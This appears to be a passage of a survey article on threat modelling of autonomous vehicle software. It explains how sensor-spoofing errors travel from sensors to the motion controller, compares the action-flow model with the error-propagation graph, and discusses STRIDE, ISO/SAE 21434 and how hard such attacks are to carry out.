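# Threat modelling of autonomous vehicle software by data-flow pattern

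## From sensor reading to steering command, and how analysts model threats

An autonomous vehicle's software passes sensor readings through a chain of functions, the last of which commands the steering, throttle and brakes. In threat modelling by data-flow pattern, analysts assess the security of this software by tracing each chain from a sensor to the motion controller, grouping the chains that run through the same functions in the same order, and mapping published attacks onto the groups. The attacks are all forms of sensor spoofing, in which someone feeds a sensor false physical input, such as a counterfeit satellite signal or a misleading sticker on the road, and the software gets a false picture of the vehicle or its surroundings.

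The field has two main published models. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, built the action-flow model, which lists the chains. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a graph of the conditions under which an error passes from one function to the next. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a security term for a survey that sorts a literature under one framework. Both models cover drones and ground robots as well as cars, because the machines share most of their software structure.

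### The driving stack

Suppose a car is doing 25 metres per second on a motorway, and 40 metres ahead another car is doing 20. The car behind has to slow down. It carries some mix of seven kinds of sensor, which Xu and colleagues describe roughly like this:

- A camera supplies images, in which software can find lane markings, signs, traffic lights and other road users.
- LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their reflections. It supplies a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions that gives the distance and shape of whatever reflected the light.
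- Radar times reflected millimetre waves. It supplies distance and speed, and it keeps working in bad weather.
- Satellite positioning (GPS is the best-known system) supplies the vehicle's position outdoors.
- An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, supplies the vehicle's own rotation, acceleration and orientation.
- Ultrasonic sensors supply distances to nearby obstacles, mostly for parking.
- A microphone supplies spoken commands, such as a new destination.

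Perception comes next. Object detection runs on the camera image and the point cloud, and it puts a box around the car ahead, labelling it as a vehicle 40 metres away. Segmentation labels the fixed parts of the scene, such as the lanes. Meanwhile, localization estimates the car's own motion and its position, the latter to within 2 to 10 centimetres according to Hoque and Hasan in *Autonomous Driving Security*. When the software has to build its map as it goes, engineers call this simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). Braking depends on localization too, since the car ahead matters much less if it is in another lane.

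A single frame doesn't show how fast the detected car is moving, so object tracking gives the car an identity and links its boxes from frame to frame. Prediction then extrapolates the track. Here the gap is shrinking by 5 metres every second, so it will close in eight seconds if nothing changes. Planning maintains a route to the destination and picks a safe speed and trajectory for the next few seconds, in this case a lower speed. Control converts that choice into brake pressure.

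At several points the software combines data from different sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2024) write in *Autonomous Vehicle Security* that using several sources makes detection more accurate and reliable. Fusion can also limit the effect of an attack. If the LiDAR data suddenly show no car ahead but the camera and radar data still show one, the combined estimate may well still include the car. How much protection this gives depends on the weight given to each sensor, which varies between designs. Localization commonly uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its estimated uncertainty. Hoque and Hasan cite an attack in which false satellite positions outweighed the LiDAR inside such a filter and the vehicle left its lane. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise treats even one compromised sensor as enough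 to degrade perception.

Xu and colleagues divide the whole stack into twelve functions. Five take sensor data directly: object detection, segmentation, localization or SLAM, speech recognition, and distance detection. The other seven use the output of those five: object tracking, environment prediction, goal planning (which breaks a task into subtasks), path routing, parking or landing planning, motion planning, and the motion controller. Hoque and Hasan instead put prediction inside planning, and *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* includes localization in perception, which leaves three components. None of these divisions is wrong, but the number of chains an analyst counts depends on which one they use.

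In a real vehicle, the functions exchange data through middleware. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes middleware as software that directs sensor data to the tasks that need it and schedules those tasks against deadlines. An arrow in an analyst's diagram should therefore correspond to a message that one program sends and another receives, and a reader can check this in the code.

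All of this assumes modular software. The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which a single neural network maps sensor data to driving commands. Shen, Wang and colleagues reported in *SoK* (2022) that industry overwhelmingly used modular designs, because engineers can debug them and write safety rules into them, and used end-to-end designs only for demonstrations. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still classed end-to-end driving as an unusual architecture. Both main models leave out end-to-end designs, and their results do not carry over to vehicles that use them, because a single network has no chain of separate named functions to trace.

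### Readings, states and commands

Xu and colleagues compress the stack into three symbols. At time $t$, $z_t$ stands for the sensor readings, $x_t$ for the estimated state and $u_t$ for the control output. The state has two parts. The vehicle's own state, $x_t^r$, includes its position and velocity. The state of its surroundings, $x_t^e$, includes nearby vehicles, lanes and pedestrians. Between state and output sit two policies: a long-term one, $\pi_T$, which is the route, and an instant one, $\pi_t$, which covers the step from this moment to the next. Leaving the route aside, one pass looks like this:

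$$z_t \;\rightarrow\; x_t = (x_t^r,\, x_t^e) \;\rightarrow\; \pi_t \;\rightarrow\; u_t \;\rightarrow\; z_{t+1}$$

On the motorway, $x_t^r$ contains the speed of 25 metres per second, $x_t^e$ contains a car 40 metres ahead travelling at 20 metres per second, and $u_t$ is the braking command. The last arrow runs outside the software, where the brakes slow the autonomous car, the gap stops shrinking, and the next LiDAR sweep measures a different distance.

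This feedback gives the software a chance to correct earlier mistakes using fresh readings. But a mistake about the vehicle's own motion can also spoil later readings of its surroundings. For example, if a false IMU reading makes the vehicle jitter, its camera images will blur, and object detection may then fail on an object that nobody tampered with.

In this notation, a spoofing attacker can alter only $z_t$, and the vehicle's own software carries the error through to the car's motion. Xu and colleagues give the example of a LiDAR attack that puts a non-existent obstacle into $x_t^e$. The planner responds to the obstacle as it would to a real one, the car brakes hard on the highway, and the traffic behind may run into it. They call such a route, from false reading to false state to plan or control to motion, an attack path.

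### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system through deliberate action. Hoque and Hasan list its parts. Assets are the things worth attacking or protecting, such as the sensors and the decision-making algorithms. Entry points are where an attacker can access the system. An attacker model specifies who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do; for example, a pedestrian at the kerb has different means from the car's owner. The analyst then lists threats and vulnerabilities, and finally mitigations.

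The results of a threat analysis depend on the assumed attacker. Xu and colleagues assume one who cannot access the vehicle's internals, change its settings or install malware, and who can only alter the environment or interfere with sensor data. They also exclude jamming, which blocks a sensor but does not make it report a false value the attacker has chosen. A chain that looks safe under these assumptions may be vulnerable to an attacker who can connect a laptop to the car's internal network.

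To find threats systematically, analysts usually start by drawing the system. The standard format is the data-flow diagram, which O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* traces to the structured design methods of the 1970s. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements: processes, which transform data; data stores; external entities outside the designer's control; the data flows between them; and trust boundaries, where the level of trust changes. In the braking example, the car ahead is an external entity, object detection and tracking are processes, and a stored road map is a data store. The most important trust boundary is at the face of the sensors.

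Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises designers to treat data that crosses a trust boundary as untrusted, and often to authenticate the calls that carry it. This advice is hard to apply to sensor input, because light reflected off a bumper carries no signature and civilian satellite signals generally lack one too. Hoque and Hasan observe that autonomous vehicles use sensor information without verifying it.

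Analysts go through the diagram's elements one by one, using STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, to ask what could happen to each. The definitions below follow Microsoft's, and the third column gives the security property that Hoque and Hasan pair with each category.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authenticity |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity |
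| Repudiation | Acts, then denies having acted | Non-repudiability |
| Information disclosure | Exposes data to people with no right to them | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that the system should have refused | Authorization |

STRIDE was developed around computers with users and passwords, and Microsoft illustrates spoofing with a stolen username and password. Sensor spoofing fits that category only loosely, because a LiDAR has no login. The categories can also overlap. In applying STRIDE, Hoque and Hasan list a fake LiDAR obstacle under spoofing, and again under denial of service when it stops the car. Microsoft recommends the checklist for novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

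Carmakers have their own procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity engineering standard for production road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International. The standard expresses risk in terms of the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the attack (ISO/SAE, 2021). *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. The analyst picks an asset, such as the braking function, and describes a damage scenario, such as the car braking hard on an empty road and being hit by the car behind. The analyst rates the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy from negligible to severe. Next, the analyst describes threat scenarios, which are high-level accounts of how the asset could be compromised, and identifies one or more attack paths for each, giving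 every path a feasibility rating. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes two ways to find attack paths. An analyst can work down from the threat scenario with an attack tree, which splits a goal into the steps that would achieve it, or work up from known weaknesses. Paths that take less effort for the attacker get a higher feasibility rating.

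The standard defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", which covers what a person does, while Xu and colleagues use the term for what happens inside the vehicle afterwards. An analyst needs both, because the risk is small if an easy action doesn't change how the vehicle drives, or if the route to the brakes is short but nobody can introduce an error.

### Why a list of threats is not enough

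Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that existing methods list isolated threats and ignore the vehicle's design and connections. For example, a list might record that an attacker can hide a car from object detection, but not whether the vehicle would then fail to brake.

Shen and colleagues collect reasons why it might brake anyway. The missed object may be too far away to matter yet for automatic emergency braking. Or tracking may carry the object through the gap. They cite an estimate that, for attacks on camera detection alone, a success rate of up to 98% can still be too low to affect the tracking result. The figure sounds implausible until one works through how a tracker operates. Take a tracker that deletes an object only after 60 frames in a row without a detection, about two seconds of video. If an attack hides the car in 98% of frames, independently each time, the chance of 60 straight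 misses in a given stretch is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. One lucky detection resets the count. (Real misses tend to cluster, so the independence assumption probably flatters the tracker.)

Errors can also grow as they pass through the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that prediction extends a position error into the future, so a phantom vehicle at medium range can become a predicted conflict close by and make the car brake. A per-component list also misses this growth, and in this case the omission makes the system look safer than it is.

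Tracing attack paths is hard in a real vehicle because, as Ebrahimi and colleagues note, its many entry points and assets produce a huge number of them. To manage this, they turn attack trees into reusable patterns and merge the patterns to find what different attacks have in common. Grouping data flows by the functions they share addresses much the same problem.

### Two levels of evaluation

Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of experiment. A component-level evaluation measures an attack's effect on one function, without the rest of the stack or feedback from the vehicle's motion. It produces figures such as a detection rate, a position error in metres or a steering error. A system-level evaluation measures how the whole vehicle drives, with every function running and that feedback included. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024)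 draws a similar line between model-level and system-level attacks, and traces how each system-level attack produces a failure.

System-level tests need either a simulator or a real vehicle. A real vehicle gives more realistic results, but Shen and colleagues put its price at about $250,000, not including a test site, and most of these experiments try to make the car do something dangerous. Simulation is cheaper, safer and easier to repeat. Many researchers have run neither kind of test. Curran and colleagues write that researchers thoroughly test whether an attack achieves its immediate goal, but that its effect on safe driving is rarely known. They add that even when an attack does cause dangerous driving, papers seldom cover the range of situations in which it would occur.

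The evidence on data-flow patterns varies in strength. An analytic model can show that a given design allows a chain from sensor to brakes, but not that an error would pass all the way along it. Counts of published attacks reflect where researchers have looked, so a chain with no published attack may be secure, hard to test, or of little interest to researchers. Source code shows whether one function feeds another, but only for one release of one program. Experiments can trace an error through the functions and show where it dies out, within the scenarios the experimenters chose. Tests on production vehicles give the most direct evidence of whether a passenger is at risk, but the manufacturer's software is usually closed, so testers may see the car brake without learning which function failed. Engineering case studies show whether a design team can use this kind of model and whether it changes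 where they put their defences.

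## Tracing every sensor-to-actuator chain: the action-flow model

Researchers who look for sensor-spoofing attacks usually pick a harmful outcome, work out which false estimate would cause it, and then design a way to produce that estimate. Xu and colleagues object that this ad hoc method gives no indication of how many attacks remain undiscovered. To find out, they listed the chains of the action-flow model, worked out what a false reading could do on each, and checked the results against the literature. They released the study in 2022 and presented it at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in Delft in July 2023.

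### The attacker and the exclusions

The study assumes an outside attacker who can affect only the vehicle's sensors and surroundings. Xu and colleagues leave out jamming because it doesn't give an attacker control and is easy to detect, with published defences for radar, satellite positioning and ultrasonic sensors. They also leave out attacks that arrive through computers and networks, such as software bugs, tampering with the car's internal network, and backdoors hidden in a neural network during training. They exclude end-to-end driving models, which they considered largely academic and not ready for commercial use. The model covers only the seven kinds of sensor described earlier, out of nearly 400 on record, so it excludes attacks on tyre-pressure sensors, for example.

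Any claim that the list is complete therefore means complete within these limits.

### Seven attack paths

The coarse level of the model uses the symbols introduced above: $z$ for sensor readings, $x^r$ for the vehicle's own state, $x^e$ for its surroundings, $\pi_T$ for the long-term policy, $\pi_t$ for the instant policy and $u$ for the control output. Xu and colleagues find five ways an error can travel through these in a single pass, and two more that need a second pass.

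| Path | Route of the error | Example from the literature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z \to x^r \to u$ | False IMU data destabilised a drone and brought it down |
| 2 | $z \to x^r \to \pi_t \to u$ | A false position inside a no-fly zone made a drone land |
| 3 | $z \to x^r \to \pi_T \to \pi_t \to u$ | Small, continuous shifts in satellite position led a car's navigation to the wrong destination |
| 4 | $z \to x^e \to \pi_t \to u$ | A non-existent obstacle made a car brake hard |
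| 5 | $z \to x^e \to \pi_T \to \pi_t \to u$ | Inaudible voice commands operated a car's navigation |
| 6 | Path 1, then path 4 | False IMU data blurred the camera image, and object detection failed |
| 7 | Path 2, then path 4 | A false position made a car read the wrong traffic light |

Paths 1 to 3 all begin with an error about the vehicle itself, and they differ in how much planning the error passes through on its way to the wheels or rotors. Paths 4 and 5 begin with an error about the surroundings. (A spoken command is an odd fit there, but the authors have only two kinds of state to choose from.)

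A two-pass attack starts with an error about the vehicle's own state and ends with one about its surroundings. Three paths could cause the first error and two could cause the second, which makes six combinations. The paper covers only two of these, mainly because some paths take effect instantly while others need long, continuous spoofing, and the two kinds are hard to combine in practice. It leaves chains of more than two passes for future work. Some limit was necessary because the vehicle's motion keeps feeding back into its sensors while it is driving, so the number of possible chains has no natural upper bound.

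The study explains the second pass as a physical effect, in which the vehicle moves wrongly and its sensors therefore see something unexpected. The published examples seem more direct. In the path 6 example, IMU data drive the image stabilisation, so false data can blur the picture even if the car is moving smoothly. In the path 7 example, the software uses the position estimate to decide which region of the image to search for the traffic light. In another two-pass attack that the study cites, false satellite positions spoil the software's correction of LiDAR points for the car's own movement. In all three cases an estimate of the vehicle's motion feeds perception inside the vehicle, and the car need not swerve or shake. An analyst who looks for these chains only by simulating the car's movement could miss them.

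### From functions to flows

The finer level of the model uses the twelve functions listed earlier. Xu and colleagues drew up that list by surveying Baidu's open-source driving platform Apollo, the software kit for DJI's drones, and academic papers.

Each complete chain from a sensor to the motion controller is an action flow, which one can write as a sequence

$$(s,\ f_1,\ f_2,\ \dots,\ f_k)$$

where $s$ is the sensor, each $f_i$ is a function, and $f_k$ is the motion controller. Dropping $s$ from the sequence gives the flow pattern, so flows that differ only in their sensor share one.

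A flow describes the vehicle, whether or not anyone can attack it, while an attack path describes in broad terms where an error goes. Many flows can share one attack path.

The study lists 44 flows, 32 of which pass through the software once and 12 twice. They reduce to 14 patterns:

| Pattern | Functions in order | Starting sensors | Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object detection → motion planning → motion controller | Radar, LiDAR, camera | 3 |
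| 2 | Object detection → object tracking → environment prediction → motion planning → motion controller | Radar, LiDAR, camera | 3 |
| 3 | Segmentation → environment prediction → motion planning → motion controller | Camera | 1 |
| 4 | Localization → motion planning → motion controller | LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning, IMU | 4 |
| 5 | Localization → environment prediction → motion planning → motion controller | LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning, IMU | 4 |
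| 6 | Localization → path routing → motion planning → motion controller | LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning, IMU | 4 |
| 7 | Localization → motion controller | LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning, IMU | 4 |
| 8 | Localization → parking or landing planning → motion planning → motion controller | LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning, IMU | 4 |
| 9 | Distance detection → parking or landing planning → motion planning → motion controller | Ultrasonic | 1 |
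| 10 | Distance detection → motion controller | Ultrasonic | 1 |
| 11, 13 | Speech recognition → goal planning → path routing, or parking or landing planning → motion planning → motion controller | Microphone | 2 |
| 12 | Speech recognition → goal planning → motion controller | Microphone | 1 |
| 14 | Localization → motion controller, then object detection → motion planning → motion controller | LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning, IMU | 12 |

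Most patterns correspond to a recognisable task. Pattern 1 makes the car stop for an obstacle or a red light. Pattern 2 follows a moving vehicle and predicts where it will go. Pattern 3 finds the lane, and pattern 4 keeps the car in the centre of it. Pattern 5 uses the car's position to give each nearby object a priority of "ignore", "caution" or "normal". Pattern 7 keeps a drone level or holds its hover, and patterns 8 and 9 handle parking and landing. Pattern 14 is so large because each of its four starting sensors leads to three second passes: one with a degraded camera image, one with a degraded point cloud, and one that searches the wrong part of the camera image.

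The two levels of the model do not match exactly. Pattern 4 has no routing step, yet the study's appendix assigns its flows to path 3, which is defined as running through the long-term policy. Pattern 10 has no planning step, yet its flow appears under path 4, which runs through the instant policy. The first pass of pattern 14 goes straight from localization to the controller, whereas path 7 has a planning step in between. These mismatches don't change the number of flows, but they suggest treating the seven paths as rough labels and relying on the flows for anything precise.

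No single vehicle is likely to have all 44 flows. The list covers cars, drones and the automated guided vehicles that move goods around warehouses, and Xu and colleagues note that some flows exist only in vehicles with particular functions and sensors. An indoor robot, for instance, cannot use satellite positioning. The list includes a chain from satellite positioning to the stabilising function, although they write elsewhere that most commercial vehicles estimate their velocity with an IMU or a camera instead. Anyone applying the model to a real car should first cross out the flows that the car lacks.

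### One pattern, four sensors

Pattern 6 illustrates the purpose of the grouping. It runs from localization through path routing and motion planning to the motion controller, and gets a vehicle to its destination.

Suppose a car is driving along a city street and should turn right at the third junction ahead. A false reading makes localization place the car one block ahead of its true position. Path routing computes the route from that position, so it puts the turn at the second junction. Motion planning picks a suitable speed and curve for the turn, and the motion controller steers the car round it. The car has turned one block too early and is on the wrong street, although every function after localization worked correctly on the input it received.

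The attack works only if the real street permits the manoeuvre. If the second junction had no right turn, the car's cameras and LiDAR would show no road there, and the planner could not follow the route. In the published attack on this pattern, the false route matched the shape of the actual roads.

An error could enter localization from any of four sensors:

- Satellite positioning supplies a position directly, so an error in the reading is already an error in position.
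- An IMU supplies acceleration and rotation, which the software adds up over time to get a change in position. Small errors add up too. A constant acceleration error $b$ produces a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after $t$ seconds, so an error of just 0.01 metres per second squared grows to 18 metres within a minute if nothing corrects it.
- A camera supplies images, and the software finds the vehicle's position by matching features in them to a map or to earlier images.
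- LiDAR supplies point clouds, which the software matches in much the same way.

These are very different physical processes, and an attacker would need different means to interfere with each. But localization produces an estimated position from each of them, and the four flows are identical from then on. An engineer therefore needs to study only once what path routing does with a wrong position.

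Among the published attacks Xu and colleagues found, only those on satellite positioning send a vehicle to the wrong destination. They argue that attacks on other sensors could do the same, especially in indoor vehicles that have no satellite receiver. This is easiest to accept when a vehicle depends on one sensor for its position. In the model, a car that fuses several sensors has four arrows going into localization, but no weights to show how much the fusion relies on each. Xu and colleagues say the model can describe attacks on fused perception, and they classify two such attacks under the flow from LiDAR to object detection. That classification records where the error entered, but not how it persisted despite the data from the other sensors.

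### 103 attack vectors

Xu and colleagues identify threats by asking what a false reading could do on each flow pattern. On pattern 1, for example, the software could detect an obstacle that doesn't exist, miss a real one, or misread a traffic sign or light. They pair each effect with each spoofing technique that might cause it, and call each pair an attack vector. This gives 103 vectors. They found demonstrations of 26 in the literature and none of the other 77.

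The total depends heavily on how finely the techniques are divided. The study splits LiDAR spoofing into three techniques and camera spoofing into two, so any effect involving LiDAR counts three times and any involving a camera counts twice. Microphone spoofing gets one entry, even though the study describes two techniques and three flows for it. Counting each sensor-effect pair once, regardless of technique, leaves 57 pairs in the published table, 21 of which have been demonstrated. This raises the demonstrated share from 25% to 37%. Most vectors still lack a demonstration, but the headline figure of 77 partly reflects how the study counts techniques.

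The word "demonstrated" also needs care. Xu and colleagues say they focus on attacks that lead to a wrong action by the vehicle, and that most of the works behind the 26 include tests in simulators or the physical world. But one work they cite for hiding an obstacle from a camera is about a T-shirt that conceals its wearer from person detectors. In Shen and colleagues' terms, that is a component-level result. It shows that an error can enter pattern 1, but not whether a car would fail to brake.

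The 77 undemonstrated vectors fall into three feasibility classes. In the first, someone has already produced the same effect through the same sensor by another technique, and the authors expect the techniques to be interchangeable. The second contains vectors they consider easy to prove, either because known methods should carry over with little change or because attackers already know how to mislead the sensor. The third contains 36 vectors that need validation because nobody had shown that the function could be misled in the way the vector requires. The other 41 vectors are in the first two classes. The authors tried one method for each of the two main assumptions behind the third class, using a detection model and a mapping program but not a complete vehicle.

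These classes are the authors' judgement. For the 41 vectors in the two easier classes, the evidence is an analogy with earlier attacks. That may well be enough to help a researcher decide where to look next, but it is weak support for the claim that all 77 vectors could cause fatal accidents. The model does not represent the vehicle's speed, the traffic around it or the chance that its software corrects the error.

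The study is also inconsistent about how much literature it covers. Its introduction gives 71 relevant papers, a passage comparing types of vehicle finds that 38 of 48 works target autonomous cars, and a passage on two-pass attacks counts 3 works out of 42. The 48 matches the number of works cited as vehicle-level attacks, but the study does not explain the other two totals. The main findings hold with any of these totals, because most of the literature targets cars and two-pass attacks are rare.

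### Which sensors start the most flows

The study's appendix gives a starting sensor for every flow, so the sensors can be ranked by reach. The figures below were counted from the published tables, and Xu and colleagues do not give this tally. Each two-pass flow counts towards the sensor that starts it.

| Starting sensor | Flows | Flows beginning at localization | Attack vectors | Vectors demonstrated |
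|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 11 | 8 | 32 | 11 |
| LiDAR | 10 | 8 | 45 | 4 |
| Satellite positioning | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| IMU | 8 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Microphone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Radar | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Ultrasonic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 32 | 103 | 26 |

Of the 44 flows, 32 run from a sensor into localization. These include 20 that pass through the software once, in patterns 4 to 8, and all 12 that pass through it twice. Four sensors feed localization, and each starts eight of these flows. The camera and LiDAR rank first and second in total flows only because they also feed object detection and, in the camera's case, segmentation.

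Localization also has proportionally fewer published attacks. At the time of the study, researchers had demonstrated attacks on only 8 of the 32 flows that begin with localization, compared with 10 of the 12 that begin with detecting an object or receiving a command. The difference is similar for vectors, with 8 of 63 demonstrated for localization and 18 of 40 for the rest.

The order of the sensors barely changes under at least one coarser division of the software, though the exact numbers mean little. The original division splits planning finely, and localization feeds several of the pieces, which could have affected the ranking. Merging path routing and parking or landing planning into motion planning reduces the 44 flows to 35 and the 14 patterns to 11. The camera then starts 9 flows, LiDAR 8, satellite positioning and the IMU 6 each, and the other three sensors 2 each. Of the 35 flows,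 24 still begin at localization.

A single false position reaches path routing, motion planning, prediction and the controller at once, so the eight flows are not eight separate opportunities for an attacker. Which of these components responds depends on what the vehicle is doing. Pattern 8, for example, involves parking, so a false position has no effect through it while the car is driving on a motorway.

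### Why reach is not risk

A large number of flows means that an error from a sensor could affect many parts of the driving software. It does not show that such an error is likely, or that it would do much harm. One way to see what is missing is to write the risk from a sensor $s$ as a sum over the flows $F(s)$ that start from it:

$$R(s) = \sum_{f \in F(s)} p_f \, q_f \, h_f$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that someone gets a suitable false reading into the sensor, $q_f$ is the probability that the error then reaches the motion controller, and $h_f$ is the harm if it does. Adding up the flows ignores the overlap just described, so the total is only a rough guide. Ranking sensors by their number of flows is equivalent to setting all three factors to 1.

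The harm $h_f$ varies widely. Radar starts only two flows, but Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which false radar readings made a vehicle stall, brake hard or change lanes. Hard braking on a motorway can kill people. The microphone starts three flows, but a false voice command may only set a destination that the passenger notices and cancels. The study rates known attacks on practical matters such as cost, range and how easily a victim would notice them, but it doesn't combine these ratings with the flows.

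As for $p_f$, the action-flow model treats each sensor as a single point where false data come in. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, model what happens inside that point. A typical sensor is itself a chain of components. A transducer turns a physical stimulus such as sound or light into an electrical signal, amplifiers and filters clean it up, and a converter turns it into numbers. Each component is a mathematical function that takes the signal $x_i$ from the previous component, together with some noise $n_i$, and passes on a new signal:

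$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i,\, n_i)$$

Chaining the components together gives the sensor's measurement, $y = f(x_1, \mathbf{n})$, where $x_1$ is the physical stimulus and $\mathbf{n}$ lists the noise at every stage. The authors then represent an attack as extra noise $\mathbf{a}'$ that somebody has added on purpose:

$$y = f(x_1,\ \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{a}')$$

Engineers already use the first of these equations to predict a sensor's accuracy, and they need to learn only one new symbol to use the second. According to Yan and colleagues, the problem is that each component treats its input as valid without checking it. The driving functions later in the chain arguably do the same, since path routing accepts whatever position localization supplies.

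In this model, an attack has two kinds of step. Injection steps get an unwanted signal into the sensor, and shaping steps use component imperfections to turn that signal into a plausible measurement. For example, an amplifier that receives too strong an input reaches its maximum output and stops following the real signal. Most known attacks need fewer than five steps. Because the steps are described mathematically, the same sequence can apply to a microphone and a motion sensor, much as one flow pattern can apply to four starting sensors. A defence has to block only one step, for instance by shielding the sensor, filtering its signal or randomising the pulses it sends out.

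Yan and colleagues also use their model to predict attacks. They show that the steps of a 2017 accelerometer attack had already appeared in work on microphones from 2013 and gyroscopes from 2015, so an analyst with the model could have predicted it. But they made this prediction in hindsight, when the right combination of steps is much easier to pick out. They also make two forward-looking predictions, which are a fairer test.

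Xu and colleagues call this sensor model complementary to their own, and the two connect because the measurement $y$ that leaves the sensor is the reading $z_t$ that enters the driving software. However, Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that alter the thing being measured. If someone puts a misleading sticker on a road sign, for example, the camera photographs the sticker accurately, and improving the camera's circuits would not help. In the action-flow table, 46 of the 103 vectors use techniques of this sort, in which the attacker places a marking or an object where the camera or LiDAR will see it. The sensor model does not cover these vectors, because the error begins with how the software interprets a correct measurement. It does cover attacks that merely make a sensor useless, which the action-flow study leaves out.

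Neither model gives a value for $p_f$. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues come closer in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (2024). They examined 12 known sensor attacks on robotic vehicles running open-source control software. The attacks cover six types, each in the form that earlier papers had demonstrated and in a worst-case form that defeats every redundant sensor at once. Two of the six types are forms of jamming or signal disruption that go beyond spoofing as the action-flow study uses the term. At first, the researchers failed to reproduce six of the 12 attacks. In one outdoor trial with false satellite signals, the vehicle's estimate of its own position did not change.

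This was because the attacks depended on conditions in the hardware, software and surroundings, many of which the original papers had not reported. Kim and colleagues found an average of 4.4 such prerequisites per attack. Redundancy is part of the difficulty, since a vehicle may carry three gyroscopes and three accelerometers, run a separate state estimate for each set, and switch estimates when the current one starts to diverge from the measurements. The action-flow diagram shows all of this as a single IMU.

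Their later results are less reassuring. Once they had satisfied the prerequisites and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked. They then checked 30,059 logs from real users and found that, on average, 57.08% of the vehicles' configurations met the conditions for an attack. That average includes the worst-case attacks, which assume away the hardest obstacles, and exploiting a vulnerable configuration still requires a nearby, motivated attacker. Even so, the results show that the conditions for an attack are not necessarily rare in practice just because the attack is difficult to reproduce, and that $p_f$ varies between vehicles in ways that a list of flows cannot capture.

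The remaining term, $q_f$, is the chance that the error survives. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* that a sensor failure does not always make the surrounding system fail. They say that feedback control, sensor fusion and intelligent perception change the outcome, but conclude that none of the three can stop sensor attacks completely. The action-flow model records only that one function passes data to another. In pattern 1, the arrow from object detection to motion planning is the same whether a phantom obstacle lasts one frame or two seconds, and whether it appears in the car's own lane or on the far side of the road.

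## Adding conditions to the chains: the error-propagation graph

Action flows leave out the conditions that determine whether a false reading reaches the brakes. Zhang and colleagues designed the error-propagation graph, published as the System Error Propagation Graph (SEPG), to record these conditions. They object that earlier surveys, including the action-flow study, do not work out whether a particular error meets the requirements of each function along its path. They compared six surveys and found none that analysed error propagation. Their graph adds conditions to a chain such as the one from object detection to motion planning, including how persistent and how near a false detection must be before the car acts on it.

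The study first appeared in September 2025. It is now in its fifth version, and several of the original counts have changed.

### Nodes and conditional links

In mathematical terms, the error-propagation graph is a hypergraph made up of nodes and one-way links. A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, whereas a link in a hypergraph can have several sources and several targets. There are three kinds of node:

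- An attack node is the point where somebody interferes, for example with a false satellite signal or a marking on a road sign.
- An error node is something the software has got wrong, such as a missed pedestrian or a false position.
- An impact node is a physical result, such as hard braking, a collision or leaving the road.

Links run from attack to error, from error to error, or from error to impact. Each link has a precondition $P_i$ for every source $v_i$ and a postcondition $Q_j$ for every target $w_j$:

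$$P_1(v_1) \wedge \dots \wedge P_n(v_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q_j(w_j;\ v_1, \dots, v_n) \quad \text{for each } j$$

A precondition is a true-or-false test. For instance, the link from detection to tracking may require a detection error that lasts several frames. A postcondition sets the properties of the resulting error. By default it copies them from the source, so an imprecise detection error leads to an imprecise tracking error. If every condition on a path from an attack node to an impact node holds, the attack is potentially feasible.

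The error-propagation graph replaces the function nodes of an action flow with nodes for the errors those functions can produce, and one function can produce several kinds. The published catalogue contains 12 attack nodes, 41 error nodes and 13 impact nodes. Object tracking accounts for five of the error nodes, because a tracker can put an object in the wrong place, follow a false path, break a track in two, lose a track, or swap the identities of two objects.

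The detail is uneven, though. Only two of the 41 error nodes concern planning (a routing error and a general "planning error"), and none concerns the motion controller. Xu and colleagues divided planning into four functions and included a path in which false IMU data destabilises a drone without any planning step. In the error-propagation graph, the same kind of attack has to pass through "planning error" because no other node fits it better.

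The graph allows no loops, so unlike a multi-round flow, it cannot show how the vehicle's changed motion feeds back to its sensors. Instead, the analyst adds a written note wherever feedback damps or amplifies an error. The graph can still show the published two-pass attacks described earlier, because their errors spread inside the vehicle. For example, the attack on LiDAR correction appears as an ordinary chain from a false satellite signal to distorted LiDAR data.

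### Six attributes

The conditions refer to six attributes of an attack or error. Impact nodes have none.

| Attribute | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error | Low, medium or high |
| Continuity | Whether the error persists | Low: one frame; medium: several frames, but unreliably; high: every frame |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults | Low: indistinguishable from them; medium: noticeable, with limited effect; high: well beyond them |
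| Moving target | Whether the attacked vehicle is moving | True or false |
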